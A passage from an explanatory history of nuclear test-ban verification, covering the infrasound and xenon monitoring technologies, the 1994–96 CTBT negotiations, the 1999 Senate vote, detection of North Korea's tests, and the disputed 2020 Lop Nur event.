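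Existing laboratory methods were too slow and insensitive for this, and in the early 1990s the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory began building an automatic instrument for the US Department of Energy. It draws in about 7 cubic metres of air an hour, dries it, and passes it over charcoal at about −125 °C, which traps the xenon. Heating the charcoal releases the gas. Further traps remove radon, a natural radioactive gas whose level in ordinary air is at least 100,000 times the xenon level the instrument is meant to detect. These xenon isotopes emit an electron together with a gamma ray or X-ray when they decay, so the detector counts a gamma ray or X-ray only if an electron arrives at the same moment. This cuts the background by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

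The instrument could detect 20 to 100 microbecquerels per cubic metre, or 20 to 100 decays a second in a million cubic metres of air. For samples collected over a few hours, it was about 100 times more sensitive than earlier published methods. But in November 1996, two months after the treaty opened for signature, the laboratory had only a prototype and a field model due for tests early in 1997. The National Research Council doubted that the instrument's detectors would stay accurate where the temperature varied, and wanted long field trials. Later units exceeded the treaty's requirements, according to *Operations of the Automated Radioxenon Sampler/Analyzer*.

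The physics does not easily explain the slow start. Scientists had measured xenon from nuclear power stations since the 1970s, and the council noted an instrument from that decade that could analyse a sample in under an hour. But there was little demand for a worldwide network of xenon detectors until a total ban was close.

### Sound too low to hear

The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, was also the first to produce infrasound records. Instruments 45 km away measured a pressure pulse of more than 780 pascals, and others picked up signals more than 1,000 km away. Sound loses less energy to the air at low frequencies, so infrasound can be detected much farther from a blast than audible sound.

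Infrasound also needs a path back to the ground. Sound bends back down at heights where its speed plus that of a tailwind exceeds its speed at the surface. This often happens at about 50 km, where winds reach up to 70 metres a second. In the northern hemisphere these winds blow eastward in winter and westward in summer, so a station east of an explosion detects it better in winter. Lower winds can change within days. Blom and Bishop describe two chemical explosions in Nevada in October 2020, less than 72 hours apart. A station to the south recorded the first but missed the second because the jet stream had weakened.

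Local wind is the main source of noise in infrasound recordings. An infrasound signal may change the air pressure by only a millionth, while ordinary wind causes changes 100 to 1,000 times larger than most signals. Engineers reduced this noise by connecting the sensor to a 300 m pipe with openings every few metres. Gusts are smaller than the pipe and average out along it, but the waves from a large explosion are more than a kilometre long and reach all the openings almost together. The pipe typically improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 20 decibels. Comparing the records of four or more such sensors shows the direction of the source.

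From the late 1940s to the 1960s, the United States relied heavily on infrasound to monitor more than 450 atmospheric tests. The National Research Council put the detection range for a 1 kt explosion at 2,000 to 5,000 km, depending on noise and season. Stations detected larger explosions from more than 10,000 km away. At long range, infrasound cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one, and a large meteor can resemble either.

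### How infrasound research lapsed

After the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, American monitors still used infrasound to check for forbidden tests and to help judge whether a seismic event was shallow enough to be an explosion. But most testing was underground, satellites could detect flashes in the atmosphere, and few other scientists needed the method. Infrasound research declined in the early 1970s, while France and China were still testing in the atmosphere. China continued until 1980.

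In 1997 the National Research Council found that the United States had "only a few experts in infrasound" and almost no facilities for research on it. Nobody had operated a global network in more than twenty years. The old sensors were large and heavy, and nobody had developed software to detect and sort signals automatically worldwide. Much of the basic information from monitoring in the 1950s and 1960s was still unpublished. The council compared the basic questions facing infrasound to those seismology had faced in the early 1960s.

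A few scientists had kept studying infrasound from storms, avalanches and the aurora, and in the 1980s they began replacing the awkward pipes with porous garden hose. The Department of Energy's laboratories also resumed some work in that decade, mostly on signals from underground tests. Simons's *Atmospheric Methods for Nuclear Test Monitoring* describes department-sponsored research on both atmospheric and underground tests, including the use of radio to detect infrasound at the top of the atmosphere.

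The test-ban negotiations created a new need for infrasound, because the international network would not include satellites and needed another quick way to detect explosions in the air. Bass, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2006) call infrasound a "once dormant branch of acoustics" and credit its return largely to the treaty. Bedard and Georges (2000), in *Atmospheric Infrasound*, give the same reason. Blom and Bishop add better weather data, faster computers and new uses such as tracking volcanoes as reasons. Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the Department of Energy's laboratories, built a prototype array for the treaty network only in 1997, the year after the treaty opened for signature.

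It is less clear how much harm the lapse did. Physicists still knew how infrasound travels, and the council thought experience from the 1950s and 1960s showed that the method might have relatively few practical limitations. Some problems would also have been hard to solve earlier. The standard American model of the atmosphere from 1976 had fewer than ten reference heights and no winds. Later models describe the air every 100 m and update the winds almost hourly. The data for this came largely from weather forecasting and were not available to researchers in the 1970s.

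The trained people and the long records of ordinary background sounds were harder to replace. The council's first research priority was to describe the world's infrasound background using data from the new treaty network, so this work could not start until the network had stations. A few stations and their staff, kept going through the 1970s and 1980s, could have done much of it before the negotiations. Keeping them would probably have cost little compared with seismology, but nobody responsible for monitoring had a pressing need for them in those years.

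### The research budget for 1997

The National Research Council lists how the Department of Energy divided its $69.6 million for research on monitoring the treaty in fiscal year 1997, which began a week after the treaty opened for signature.

| Area of research | Budget |
|---|---|
| Satellite systems | $45.1 million |
| Seismic methods | $11.6 million |
| Automatic data processing | $6.5 million |
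| Radionuclide systems | $3.4 million |
| Hydroacoustic methods | $1.2 million |
| Infrasonic methods | $1.1 million |
| Statistics | $0.6 million |
| On-site inspection | $0.2 million |

Seismology received about two-thirds of the money for the four methods used in the international network. Infrasound, which needed the most rebuilding, received about 6 per cent. Some of this imbalance makes sense, because small underground tests were the hardest to monitor. The $1.2 million budget for hydroacoustics is a poor measure of what the method had cost to develop. It was enough because the Navy had already paid for most of the basic work, whereas infrasound had no comparable funder.

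The Defense Department divided its programme for outside researchers similarly, with $7.1 million for seismology and $1.7 million for all other methods combined. The $8.8 million total was well below the roughly $12 million a year that supported outside research in 1995 and 1996. The council warned that funding for basic research was falling just as the treaty widened the range of methods that needed it.

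## 1994 to 1996: what the treaty negotiators accepted

When talks on a total ban opened in Geneva in January 1994, the seismic network was much further developed than the methods for detecting infrasound and radioactive gases. The treaty, which negotiators finished in August 1996, relies on all three, and it also settled several disputes that research could not have resolved.

### Why governments wanted a treaty by 1996

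Much of the pressure came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Under it, most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promised to work towards disarmament. Many states without nuclear weapons saw a test ban as part of that bargain. In 1990 the nuclear powers refused to commit to negotiating one, and a conference reviewing the NPT ended without a final declaration. The treaty's initial 25-year term ended in 1995, when its members would have to decide whether to extend it.

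Meanwhile the nuclear powers were stopping their tests, mostly for domestic reasons. In Kazakhstan, a popular movement formed in 1989 to close the Semipalatinsk site after radioactive gas escaped from tests there. President Gorbachev announced a halt to Soviet testing in October 1991. President Mitterrand of France, facing a challenge from environmentalists, halted French tests in April 1992. That October President George H. W. Bush, who wanted to continue testing, signed a spending bill to which Congress had attached a nine-month moratorium. The law also required the president to plan for a worldwide ban by 30 September 1996, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996). Britain had to stop too, because it tested in Nevada.

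None of these decisions followed an advance in monitoring. In *Unfinished Business* (2009), Johnson gives campaigners much of the credit and thinks the American moratorium would probably have ended in 1993 if Bush had been re-elected. She ran Greenpeace's international test-ban campaign until 1992 and later co-founded the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, so she was not a neutral observer. But she reported on the talks from Geneva throughout and afterwards interviewed several of the ambassadors.

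In December 1993, 156 states in the UN General Assembly supported the mandate for the talks. Non-aligned countries wanted to finish before the NPT conference of April 1995, fearing that the nuclear powers would lose interest in a test ban once the NPT was extended. The nuclear powers refused to accept a timetable. In May 1995 the NPT's members extended it indefinitely, with an understanding that a test ban would follow no later than 1996. China conducted another nuclear test that month, and in June France announced up to eight more tests in the South Pacific. The protests that followed increased the political pressure to meet the deadline.

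### One kiloton as a design figure

Peter Marshall, a British seismologist, coordinated the technical work on monitoring throughout the negotiations. He worked for the verification branch of Britain's nuclear weapons establishment, had taken part in the three-power talks of 1977 to 1980, and had belonged to the Group of Scientific Experts since 1976. In the first year his experts compared seven technologies and drew up six possible networks, four to detect explosions of 1 kt, one for 5 kt and one for 0.1 kt.

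The negotiators chose 1 kt. Many delegates worried that the nuclear powers would treat this figure as permission to test below it, so Marshall had to stress that it was a baseline for designing an affordable network. The scientists expected the different methods together to detect much smaller explosions, and thought that uncertainty about the real limit would deter cheating.

Marshall offered several designs and explained the policy consequences of each, whereas the experts of 1958 had proposed only one. Johnson believes this openness made the disagreements less political, because delegations with few experts of their own could understand what they were choosing.

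SIPRI reported an estimate that the treaty's verification authority would cost $100 million to set up and $60 to 80 million a year to run. The estimate is only rough because it dates from before the negotiators had agreed on the network. It is still a small fraction of what Arthur Dean had told Kennedy the original Geneva network would cost, and adjusting for inflation would widen the gap. Most of the new stations would send their data automatically to a single centre, whereas the posts planned in 1958 needed resident staff.

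The delegations also argued about who would pay. Until August 1995 the United States wanted each state to pay to run the stations on its own territory. Most others objected that this would burden some countries unfairly and delay stations that the network needed. Under the treaty, members share the costs according to the United Nations scale of contributions. A state that pays for its own stations can deduct the expense, up to half its annual contribution.

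### Bargaining over the networks

The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) lists the final numbers, which add up to 321 stations and 16 laboratories.

| Part of the system | Proposed during the talks | In the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | about 50 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 100 to 150 | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 16 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | about 60; China and Pakistan wanted none | 60 |
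| Radionuclide stations | 75 or 100; Russia wanted 20 and three aircraft | 80, of which 40 also measure noble gases |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 5 to 10 | 16 |
| Electromagnetic-pulse sensors | about 60, proposed by China | none |
| Satellites | an international network, proposed by China | none |

The seismic network caused the least trouble. By October 1995 the negotiators had agreed on the 50 primary stations, and 27 of them were already sending data to the centre in Virginia as part of GSETT-3, the Group of Scientific Experts' third test. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995) reports that experts expected the seismic stations alone to detect and identify explosions down to 1 kt with very high confidence. Some governments disliked the expense or did not want a station near a sensitive site, while others were keen to host one for research. Most of the 120 auxiliary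 stations already belonged to national or university networks. They added fairly little to the treaty organisation's budget because it would pay for their upgrades and data links but not their ordinary running costs.

The experts aimed for a 90 per cent chance of detecting radioactive debris from a 1 kt explosion within 14 days, and recommended 70 to 80 stations. Russia argued that violations would be rare and that a large permanent network would waste money. It preferred a small network and three aircraft that could fly to the site of a suspicious event. Other delegations asked who would own, equip and fly the planes.

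Russia gave up its proposal for sampling aircraft in a trade over the location of monitoring stations. In January 1996, when the network seemed almost settled, Russia asked for four additional stations close to the nuclear powers' test sites. The nuclear powers were by then moving towards a ban on explosions of any size, and Russia wanted to be sure that nobody could use an old site for secret tests below 1 kt. China objected that its site, Lop Nor, was already monitored more closely than the world average. The United States arranged a compromise in which one planned seismic station moved from California to Nevada, another, in Kazakhstan, moved closer to the Chinese border, and Russia dropped the aircraft. The National Research Council attributed the loss of airborne sampling to its cost, but by Johnson's account Russia had proposed the planes to save money.

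The radioactivity experts also disagreed about noble gases, the only debris likely to escape from a well-contained underground test. All but one of the delegations in the expert group eventually wanted the network to measure them. They argued that these gases could show within ten days whether an ambiguous event was nuclear, and would make a decoupled test riskier. China replied that the benefit was hard to judge, that the cost was significant, and that a station would have to be very close to an explosion to detect the gas. It was willing to let inspectors look for noble gases at a suspected site, but proposed postponing the decision about the network until after further study. That proposal had some merit, because the American instrument for measuring xenon automatically was still a prototype when the treaty opened for signature. In the final bargaining China accepted noble-gas equipment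 at 40 of the 80 stations, to be ready when the treaty took effect. The treaty's list of stations does not show which 40.

Cost determined the size of the hydroacoustic network. The first plan had four stations for each of the Atlantic, Indian and Pacific oceans, one south of Africa, and three auxiliary stations to help locate explosions and cover breakdowns. Negotiators cut the total from 16 to 11, five of them cheaper seismic stations on islands or coasts. The auxiliary stations would have helped with locating explosions, the network's main weakness.

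### Satellites and infrasound

China and Pakistan wanted the international system to include its own satellites, along with ground sensors for the electromagnetic pulse of an explosion in the air. They thought these would make infrasound unnecessary. Most delegations considered a dedicated satellite network far too expensive. They were more interested in the pulse sensors but feared false alarms from lightning. China said that software could distinguish lightning from a bomb, but other experts doubted it.

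The dispute was also about access to information. China and Pakistan did not want any state to use its own intelligence against another under the treaty, and few states had suitable satellites. An international satellite network would have given every member the same data. When China finally accepted that the majority would not pay for satellites, both countries also dropped their objections to infrasound.

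Russia had suggested starting with a modest system and adding new methods over time, but the United States, Britain and France rejected this as an open-ended commitment. The treaty requires its members to cooperate in studying satellites and electromagnetic pulse sensors. Adding either to the monitoring system would require amending the treaty, while changing the number of stations in an existing network is a simpler administrative step.

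### What the data centre may conclude

Only the United States had run an international data centre on the planned scale, and it wanted the new one to process, store and distribute data without interpreting them. Few other governments could analyse so much data themselves. In February 1996 Ralph Alewine, the American coordinating this part of the talks, set out three options and described the one closest to the American position as the cheapest. Other negotiators pointed out that it would be cheap for the organisation but expensive for its members, because each would need its own analysts.

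Germany was the first Western ally to side publicly with the poorer states. In May the delegations settled on an expanded version of Alewine's second option. The centre would screen events by agreed criteria and give technical help to states that asked for it, but member states would decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The test in Virginia had shown that one centre could handle the data, but could not show how much judgment governments would trust it to exercise.

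### How much had already been demonstrated

Corden writes in a 2013 article on the treaty that nearly four decades of research had "laid the groundwork" for its verification system. This is true of the seismic network and the data centre, which the negotiators adopted largely as the Group of Scientific Experts had designed them. At the end of 1995 the draft treaty still had more than 1,200 pairs of brackets around disputed wording, but the Acronym Institute reports that the negotiators had by then substantially agreed on the locations of the seismic, radionuclide and hydroacoustic stations.

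Prior demonstration does not explain the negotiators' decisions about the other networks. Negotiators approved 60 infrasound stations, although research on the method had lapsed in the 1970s and barely resumed, and 40 noble-gas stations before the equipment was ready. They left out satellites and aircraft, which the United States had used for decades. The National Academies noted in 1997 that six operational manuals, which would set the technical requirements for the stations, the data centre and inspections, had not yet been written.

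Seismic monitoring had improved greatly by the late 1960s, but that had not been enough to produce a treaty. Johnson observes that in the 1990s the American delegation still pressed for strong verification but no longer made demands that nobody could meet. The United States also did not need the international system to cover everything, since according to Corden it continues to rely mainly on its own monitoring.

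The seismic research still mattered a great deal, because underground tests had been the main technical obstacle since 1958. Negotiators had a working seismic network to detect them, so they could take more risks with the other methods. The tests that infrasound and hydrophones would detect had been illegal for most countries since 1963, and national satellites already monitored the atmosphere for explosions. If the seismic network had been as unprepared as infrasound was, the talks would probably have had to start with the same arguments as in 1959.

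### Intelligence as evidence

The mandate called for a treaty that was "multilaterally and effectively verifiable", and both sides in the dispute over national intelligence cited that phrase. Non-aligned states said that a multilateral system could not depend on information that only a few countries had. The United States answered that verification would not be effective if states had to ignore what they knew. It pointed to Iraq, whose advanced nuclear weapons programme international inspectors had missed until 1991.

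China and Pakistan wanted to exclude all National Technical Means. Both said they had been victims of false American intelligence. Russia would accept satellites and seismic stations but not intercepted communications or spies. France suggested giving national data less weight than data from the international system, and South Africa suggested having the treaty organisation evaluate the national data. The American delegation rejected these compromises and called the issue a "treaty breaker". Officials in Washington had warned that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would refuse to certify the treaty to the Senate if they could not use their own sources.

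Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks in 1996, wrote a text that lets states use National Technical Means in ways consistent with international law. Russia understood this to exclude espionage. Ramaker also stated for the record that verification would rest on objective information and respect the sovereignty of states, which was enough for China to drop the matter.

### Thirty votes for an inspection

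The experts readily agreed that inspectors should look for aftershocks and radioactive xenon, which fade within weeks, and for underground cavities, rubble and radioactive argon, which last longer. Their list resembled the one from the 1958 Conference of Experts, and the dispute was again over who could order an inspection.

The United States wanted inspections to go ahead unless a majority of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council voted to stop them, because it feared that delay would let evidence disappear. China, India, Pakistan and Israel wanted no inspection to go ahead unless two-thirds or even three-quarters of the council approved it. China feared that the United States and its allies would have enough votes to send inspectors whenever they liked, and Israel was concerned that hostile neighbours would use inspections to get into its nuclear facility at Dimona.

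Ramaker proposed approval by a simple majority of 26 votes. The United States said it could accept this, but China said it could not sign. China asked for two-thirds, or 34 votes, and then for three-fifths. In August 1996, after direct talks, the two governments agreed on 30. This was the only substantive change Ramaker made after declaring the text closed in June.

Under the final rules, any member may request an inspection based on international data, its own data or both. Inspectors must reach the site within a week of the request. They start with less intrusive methods and need a separate vote before they can drill. They may stay for 60 days, with a possible extension of up to 70 more. The inspected state may shield installations unrelated to the treaty. A state that makes a frivolous or abusive request may have to pay for the inspection.

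These rules set no annual quota of inspections, the issue that had divided Kennedy and Khrushchev. The change owed more to other arms-control treaties than to seismology. In 1987 Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections in a treaty on medium-range missiles. Negotiators then worked out short-notice inspections, with protection for unrelated secrets, for the Chemical Weapons Convention, completed shortly before the test-ban talks began. In the chemical weapons talks, the United States had demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" in 1984, then retreated after the Soviet Union agreed. Johnson reports two explanations, that the demand had been insincere, or that American defence agencies and chemical companies took it seriously only once a treaty seemed likely. Either way, the United States had not had to decide how much inspection it would accept at home while the Soviet Union was refusing inspections.

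### From a few kilograms to zero

At first, the nuclear powers did not intend to ban every explosion. They discussed among themselves how large an explosion could be without counting as a test. The Acronym Institute gives the limits they reportedly wanted.

| Country | Largest explosion it wanted to keep legal, in TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg |
| Britain | 40 to 50 kg |
| Russia | at least 10 tons |
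| France | 100 to 300 tons |
| China | possibly several hundred tons |

The United States had the most advanced equipment and could learn the most from very small explosions, so a low limit would have favoured it. China officially called for a ban on any release of nuclear energy from a weapon test, mainly to prevent the others from agreeing on a limit of a few kilograms. After the NPT extension, the US Department of Defense pushed for a limit of 500 tons, which the Department of Energy and the arms-control agency opposed.

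A zero-yield limit did not favour the country with the best laboratories. France, under heavy criticism for its new tests, endorsed it on 10 August 1995, and President Clinton followed on 11 August, Britain in September and Russia in October. Clinton had a report in which JASON, a panel of scientists advising the government, concluded that tests below 1 kt would add little to the safety of American weapons. The nuclear powers adopted wording that Australia had proposed in March, a ban on "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), they understand this to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Experiments that stay below that point remain legal.

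China was the last to agree because it wanted an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions in mining and construction. It settled for a clause that lets a conference consider the exception ten years after the treaty takes effect, and approve it only if every member agrees.

The zero-yield rule had little to do with what the monitoring system could detect. The American limit of 1.8 kg was more than 500,000 times smaller than the 1 kt that experts had designed the network to detect, and nobody proposed a network that could detect an explosion that small. Clinton relied on JASON's judgment about the value of small tests, and the other powers had their own political reasons. The decision fits the Office of Technology Assessment's point that the acceptable risk depends on what a country could gain by cheating.

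Clinton attached six safeguards to the decision, much as the Joint Chiefs had attached four to the 1963 treaty. Clinton's safeguards included continued research on monitoring, maintenance of the weapons laboratories, and the option of leaving the CTBT if the president could no longer certify a critical weapon without testing.

### The list of 44 states

Most diplomats had assumed that the rule for bringing the treaty into force would be easy to settle at the end of the negotiations. Many wanted a fixed number of ratifications, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed 65. Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt insisted that the treaty should not take effect until all eight states believed able to test had ratified it: the five nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and Israel. Naming only those eight would have offended some of them, so the delegations looked for a longer list that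 included them.

Ramaker's draft of 28 May 1996 used a British proposal under which the treaty could take effect only after 37 listed countries had ratified it, all of them hosts of primary seismic stations or radionuclide laboratories. India, which wanted the treaty tied to a timetable for nuclear disarmament, called this coercion and withdrew its stations from the monitoring system. On 20 June Ramaker proposed that 75 ratifications could be enough if some of the listed countries had still not ratified after five years. Britain and Russia rejected this at once.

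Under the final text, the treaty takes effect only after 44 named states ratify it. All were members of the Geneva conference that had nuclear power or research reactors, and India could not remove itself from the list. If any of the 44 fails to ratify, the states that have ratified may meet to discuss how to speed up the process, but they cannot waive the requirement. The United States would have preferred a more flexible rule, but the Acronym Institute thinks it was too absorbed in the fight over inspections to press for one.

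In August India blocked the treaty in Geneva, where decisions required consensus. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the assembly that India would never sign. As of September 2026, nine of the 44 states had not ratified, according to the Arms Control Association. The treaty has therefore never entered into force, so no state can request an inspection under it.

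## 1996 to 2026: building the network and arguing about small explosions

The CTBT's signatories began building its monitoring system without waiting for the treaty to take effect. In November 1996 they set up a preparatory commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO, to install the stations and run the data centre. By February 2026, more than 29 years after signature, the commission had certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities as meeting its technical standards, according to CTBTO (2026). The Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025) gives the same count for the previous autumn, so progress on the last tenth of the system is slow.

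The commission needs a government's permission to build a station and depends on that government to keep sending data. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at Nyonoksa, during the recovery of a Russian nuclear-powered missile, killed at least five scientists. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) reports that over the following week Russia switched off treaty network stations along the expected path of the radioactive plume. Russian officials answered that states send the data voluntarily, which is largely true until the treaty takes effect.

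Equipment also wears out before the network is finished. The commission did not announce full hydroacoustic coverage, the system's first, until it had repaired a hydrophone station in the Indian Ocean in 2026 (CTBTO, *HA08 North repaired*, 2026). Its engineers now plan replacements over a rolling 20-year period to spread the cost. Sergio Barrientos, who directs Chile's seismological centre, told the commission's 2025 conference that losing experienced staff kept him awake at night. The decline of infrasound research in the 1970s suggests he is right to worry. In August 2026, The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) described funding problems that also threatened the monitoring work.

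### Xenon measurement arrives late

Automatic xenon measurement took the longest to get ready. When the negotiators approved noble-gas equipment for 40 stations, the American instrument was still a prototype. Sweden, France and Russia developed their own instruments, and from 1999 laboratories in several countries tested the four designs side by side. The commission certified its first noble-gas system in 2010, fourteen years after the treaty opened for signature.

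The trial also exposed a problem that the developers had not allowed for in their plan to tell bombs from reactors by the age of their xenon. Factories that make medical isotopes irradiate uranium for a few days and dissolve it soon afterwards, so the xenon they release is young and can resemble that of an explosion. A handful of these factories released more xenon than all the world's nuclear power stations together. Analysts had to learn the normal xenon level at each monitoring station before they could recognise an abnormal one, and they could not begin until the stations were collecting samples.

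### The Senate says no

President Clinton signed the treaty on the day it opened and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed it and delayed it for two years. When Democrats pressed for a vote, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, scheduled one with less than two weeks' notice. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Approval needed 67 votes, and only four Republicans voted in favor.

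Opponents argued mainly that the United States could not be sure of its warheads without testing them and that it could not catch a country that cheated. Ten days before the vote, The Washington Post reported that the Central Intelligence Agency had concluded it could not monitor very small tests precisely enough to ensure compliance. Richard Lugar, a Republican who had supported earlier arms-control treaties, said he was not convinced that the verification system was up to its task. The two main American societies of geophysicists and seismologists disagreed, saying in a joint statement that no country could rely on hiding a programme of tests, even small ones.

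Both sides could be right, since they were answering different questions. The treaty bans explosions of any size, and no network will ever detect an explosion of a few kilograms in a tunnel on the other side of the world. This zero-yield rule had helped the nuclear powers to agree in 1995, but it let critics object that nobody could fully verify the treaty. The seismologists were instead judging whether a state could run a useful test programme in secret.

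On 16 August 1997 seismographs recorded a small event near Russia's Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya, and some American officials suspected a nuclear test. Seismologists placed it under the Kara Sea, more than 100 km from the site, and found that its waves looked like those of an earthquake.

Better seismology probably would not have changed the result. The treaty fell 19 votes short after a few days of hearings, with the vote almost entirely along party lines, and the doubts about warheads would have remained. Many senators had decided how to vote on other grounds, and concerns about verification gave them a respectable technical reason.

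### Two panels and their thresholds

After the vote, Clinton asked General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to look for ways to win senators over. At Shalikashvili's request, the National Academy of Sciences studied the technical objections and published its findings in 2002. Its panel judged that the completed network could detect and identify explosions down to about 100 tons in hard rock anywhere in Europe, Asia, North Africa or North America, and down to 10 tons or less at Novaya Zemlya. An explosion in dry, loose sediment could be about ten times larger and produce the same signal. The panel concluded that, even with every plausible method of evasion, no state could be confident of hiding an underground explosion larger than 1 or 2 kt.

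A second panel found in 2012, when most of the stations were running, that seismic monitoring had improved substantially and that hiding a test behind a large mining blast had become less credible. Decoupling remained the main worry. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), the panel expected a cavity in other rock to reduce the signal by a factor of only 20 to 40, compared with about 70 in salt. A tester also could not know the factor in advance, which would make it hard to decide how large a device could be fired without detection.

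The panel then assessed what a state could gain by cheating. Tests below 100 tons could help with warhead safety and with simple low-yield weapons. Between 100 tons and 1 kt, a state could also validate some untested designs and try out improved or more compact ones. The panel could make this kind of judgment because it included weapons designers as well as seismologists. Negotiators in the 1950s had wanted the same from seismologists, who could not supply it.

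In February 2026 the CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said the network could identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, a higher threshold than the 2002 panel's 100 tons. The panel assumed a complete network, hard rock and the better-covered continents, whereas Floyd was probably giving a cautious figure for the whole world. Both thresholds are lower than the 1 kt for which the negotiators designed the system.

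### Six tests in North Korea

North Korea's six nuclear tests were trials of the network while it was still under construction. The country had not signed the treaty and usually announced its tests, so nobody disputed for long whether they had happened. The magnitudes below are body-wave values from the treaty's data centre.

| Date | Magnitude | Xenon |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | at Yellowknife in Canada, about two weeks later |
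| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | none |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | at Takasaki in Japan, 55 days later |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | nothing conclusive |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | nothing conclusive |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | reported by South Korea; nothing conclusive from the network |

North Korea's smallest test, in 2006, had a yield of less than 1 kt by the American government's estimate. More than 20 of the treaty's seismic stations recorded it, although the network was only a little over half built. For the January 2016 test, 27 primary stations contributed to the first automatic detection. According to the Seismological Society of America, the area of uncertainty around the calculated location shrank from 800 square kilometres to about 100 over the six tests. Even the largest area was within the treaty's limit for an inspection.

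Seismologists had to change methods to identify the tests as explosions. The early tests produced stronger surface waves than explosions of their size normally do, which put them close to the line that separates explosions from earthquakes in a comparison of Ms with mb. The ratio of P-waves to shear waves (S or Lg), measured at high frequency at regional stations, worked better, and two such ratios used together classify all six tests correctly. Wang, Schmandt and Kiser (2020) note in *Seismic Discrimination of Controlled Explosions and Earthquakes Near Mount St. Helens* that the method works well at magnitude 4 and above for stations at least 200 km away, but that its value is less clear for smaller events recorded at shorter distances.

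The xenon record was patchy. The Canadian station detected xenon in 2006 even though it was more than 7,000 km away and only about ten of the planned 40 noble-gas systems were running. South Korea, Sweden and the United States also collected radioactive gas or debris closer to the site. The 2009 test was several times larger, yet nobody found any radioactive gas or debris from it, so finding no xenon is weak evidence that no test took place. In 2013 the gas seems to have stayed underground for weeks before escaping. By the time it reached Japan, more than ten half-lives of xenon-133 had passed, leaving less than a thousandth of that isotope. The ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133 still fitted an explosion on the date of the test, but the short-lived isotopes that might have shown whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium had decayed.

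Experts with good instruments disagreed about whether North Korea carried out very small nuclear tests in 2010, even though it was one of the most closely watched places on Earth. The Swedish physicist Lars-Erik De Geer argued in 2012 that radioactive gas and particles collected in the region in May 2010 pointed to such tests. Three American seismologists, David Schaff, Won-Young Kim and Paul Richards, searched the seismic records and concluded that any explosion was no larger than a few tons, unless it was decoupled. In 2015 two seismologists, Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen, found a tiny signal from 12 May 2010 and identified it as a nuclear test. Kim, Richards and others then examined the same event with more data and concluded that it looked like an earthquake.

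### The event of 22 June 2020

A similar argument began between governments in 2026. On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, one of them on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide them. The United States had never before directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory. China called the charge groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

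On 17 February DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw gave the details. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 km away at Lop Nur, China's test site. Yeaw said the event, at 09:18 GMT, was inconsistent with an earthquake or mining blasts and was almost certainly a single explosion. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), he would not answer when a reporter asked whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic record.

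The ten tests China carried out at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026). The smallest moved the ground about 140 times as much as the 2020 event.

Floyd had said on 6 February that the network detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time. After Yeaw's talk he added that it had recorded two very small events at 09:18, twelve seconds apart, both far below the 500 tons at which it can identify an explosion. He said nobody could confidently assess the cause from these data alone. His two statements are compatible. The CTBTO had not reported such faint signals until someone asked about a particular minute.

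The two events also do not fit easily with Yeaw's single explosion. Floyd's positions for them are about 60 km apart, but this may mean little because signals this weak give very poor locations.

In its own analysis, the Norwegian institute NORSAR found a small signal from the region at 09:18 with strong P-waves relative to S-waves, as an explosion would produce. But an earthquake can look the same from one direction, and NORSAR had a weak signal from one good station. It announced on 19 February that it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Ben Dando, its head of seismology, told NPR that the event might still be natural.

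In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. This is only weak evidence against a test, because the site is large and a test deep in a tunnel might not disturb the surface.

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, re-examined the network's own recordings. He used waveform cross-correlation, in which a computer slides the recording of a known event along new data to find stretches of similar shape. The method can find signals about ten times smaller than those found by the usual detector, which only looks for a rise in energy above the noise. Kitov knew only the date, so he searched three days of data from a region of about seven degrees by nine around Lop Nur, using 76 known events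 as patterns.

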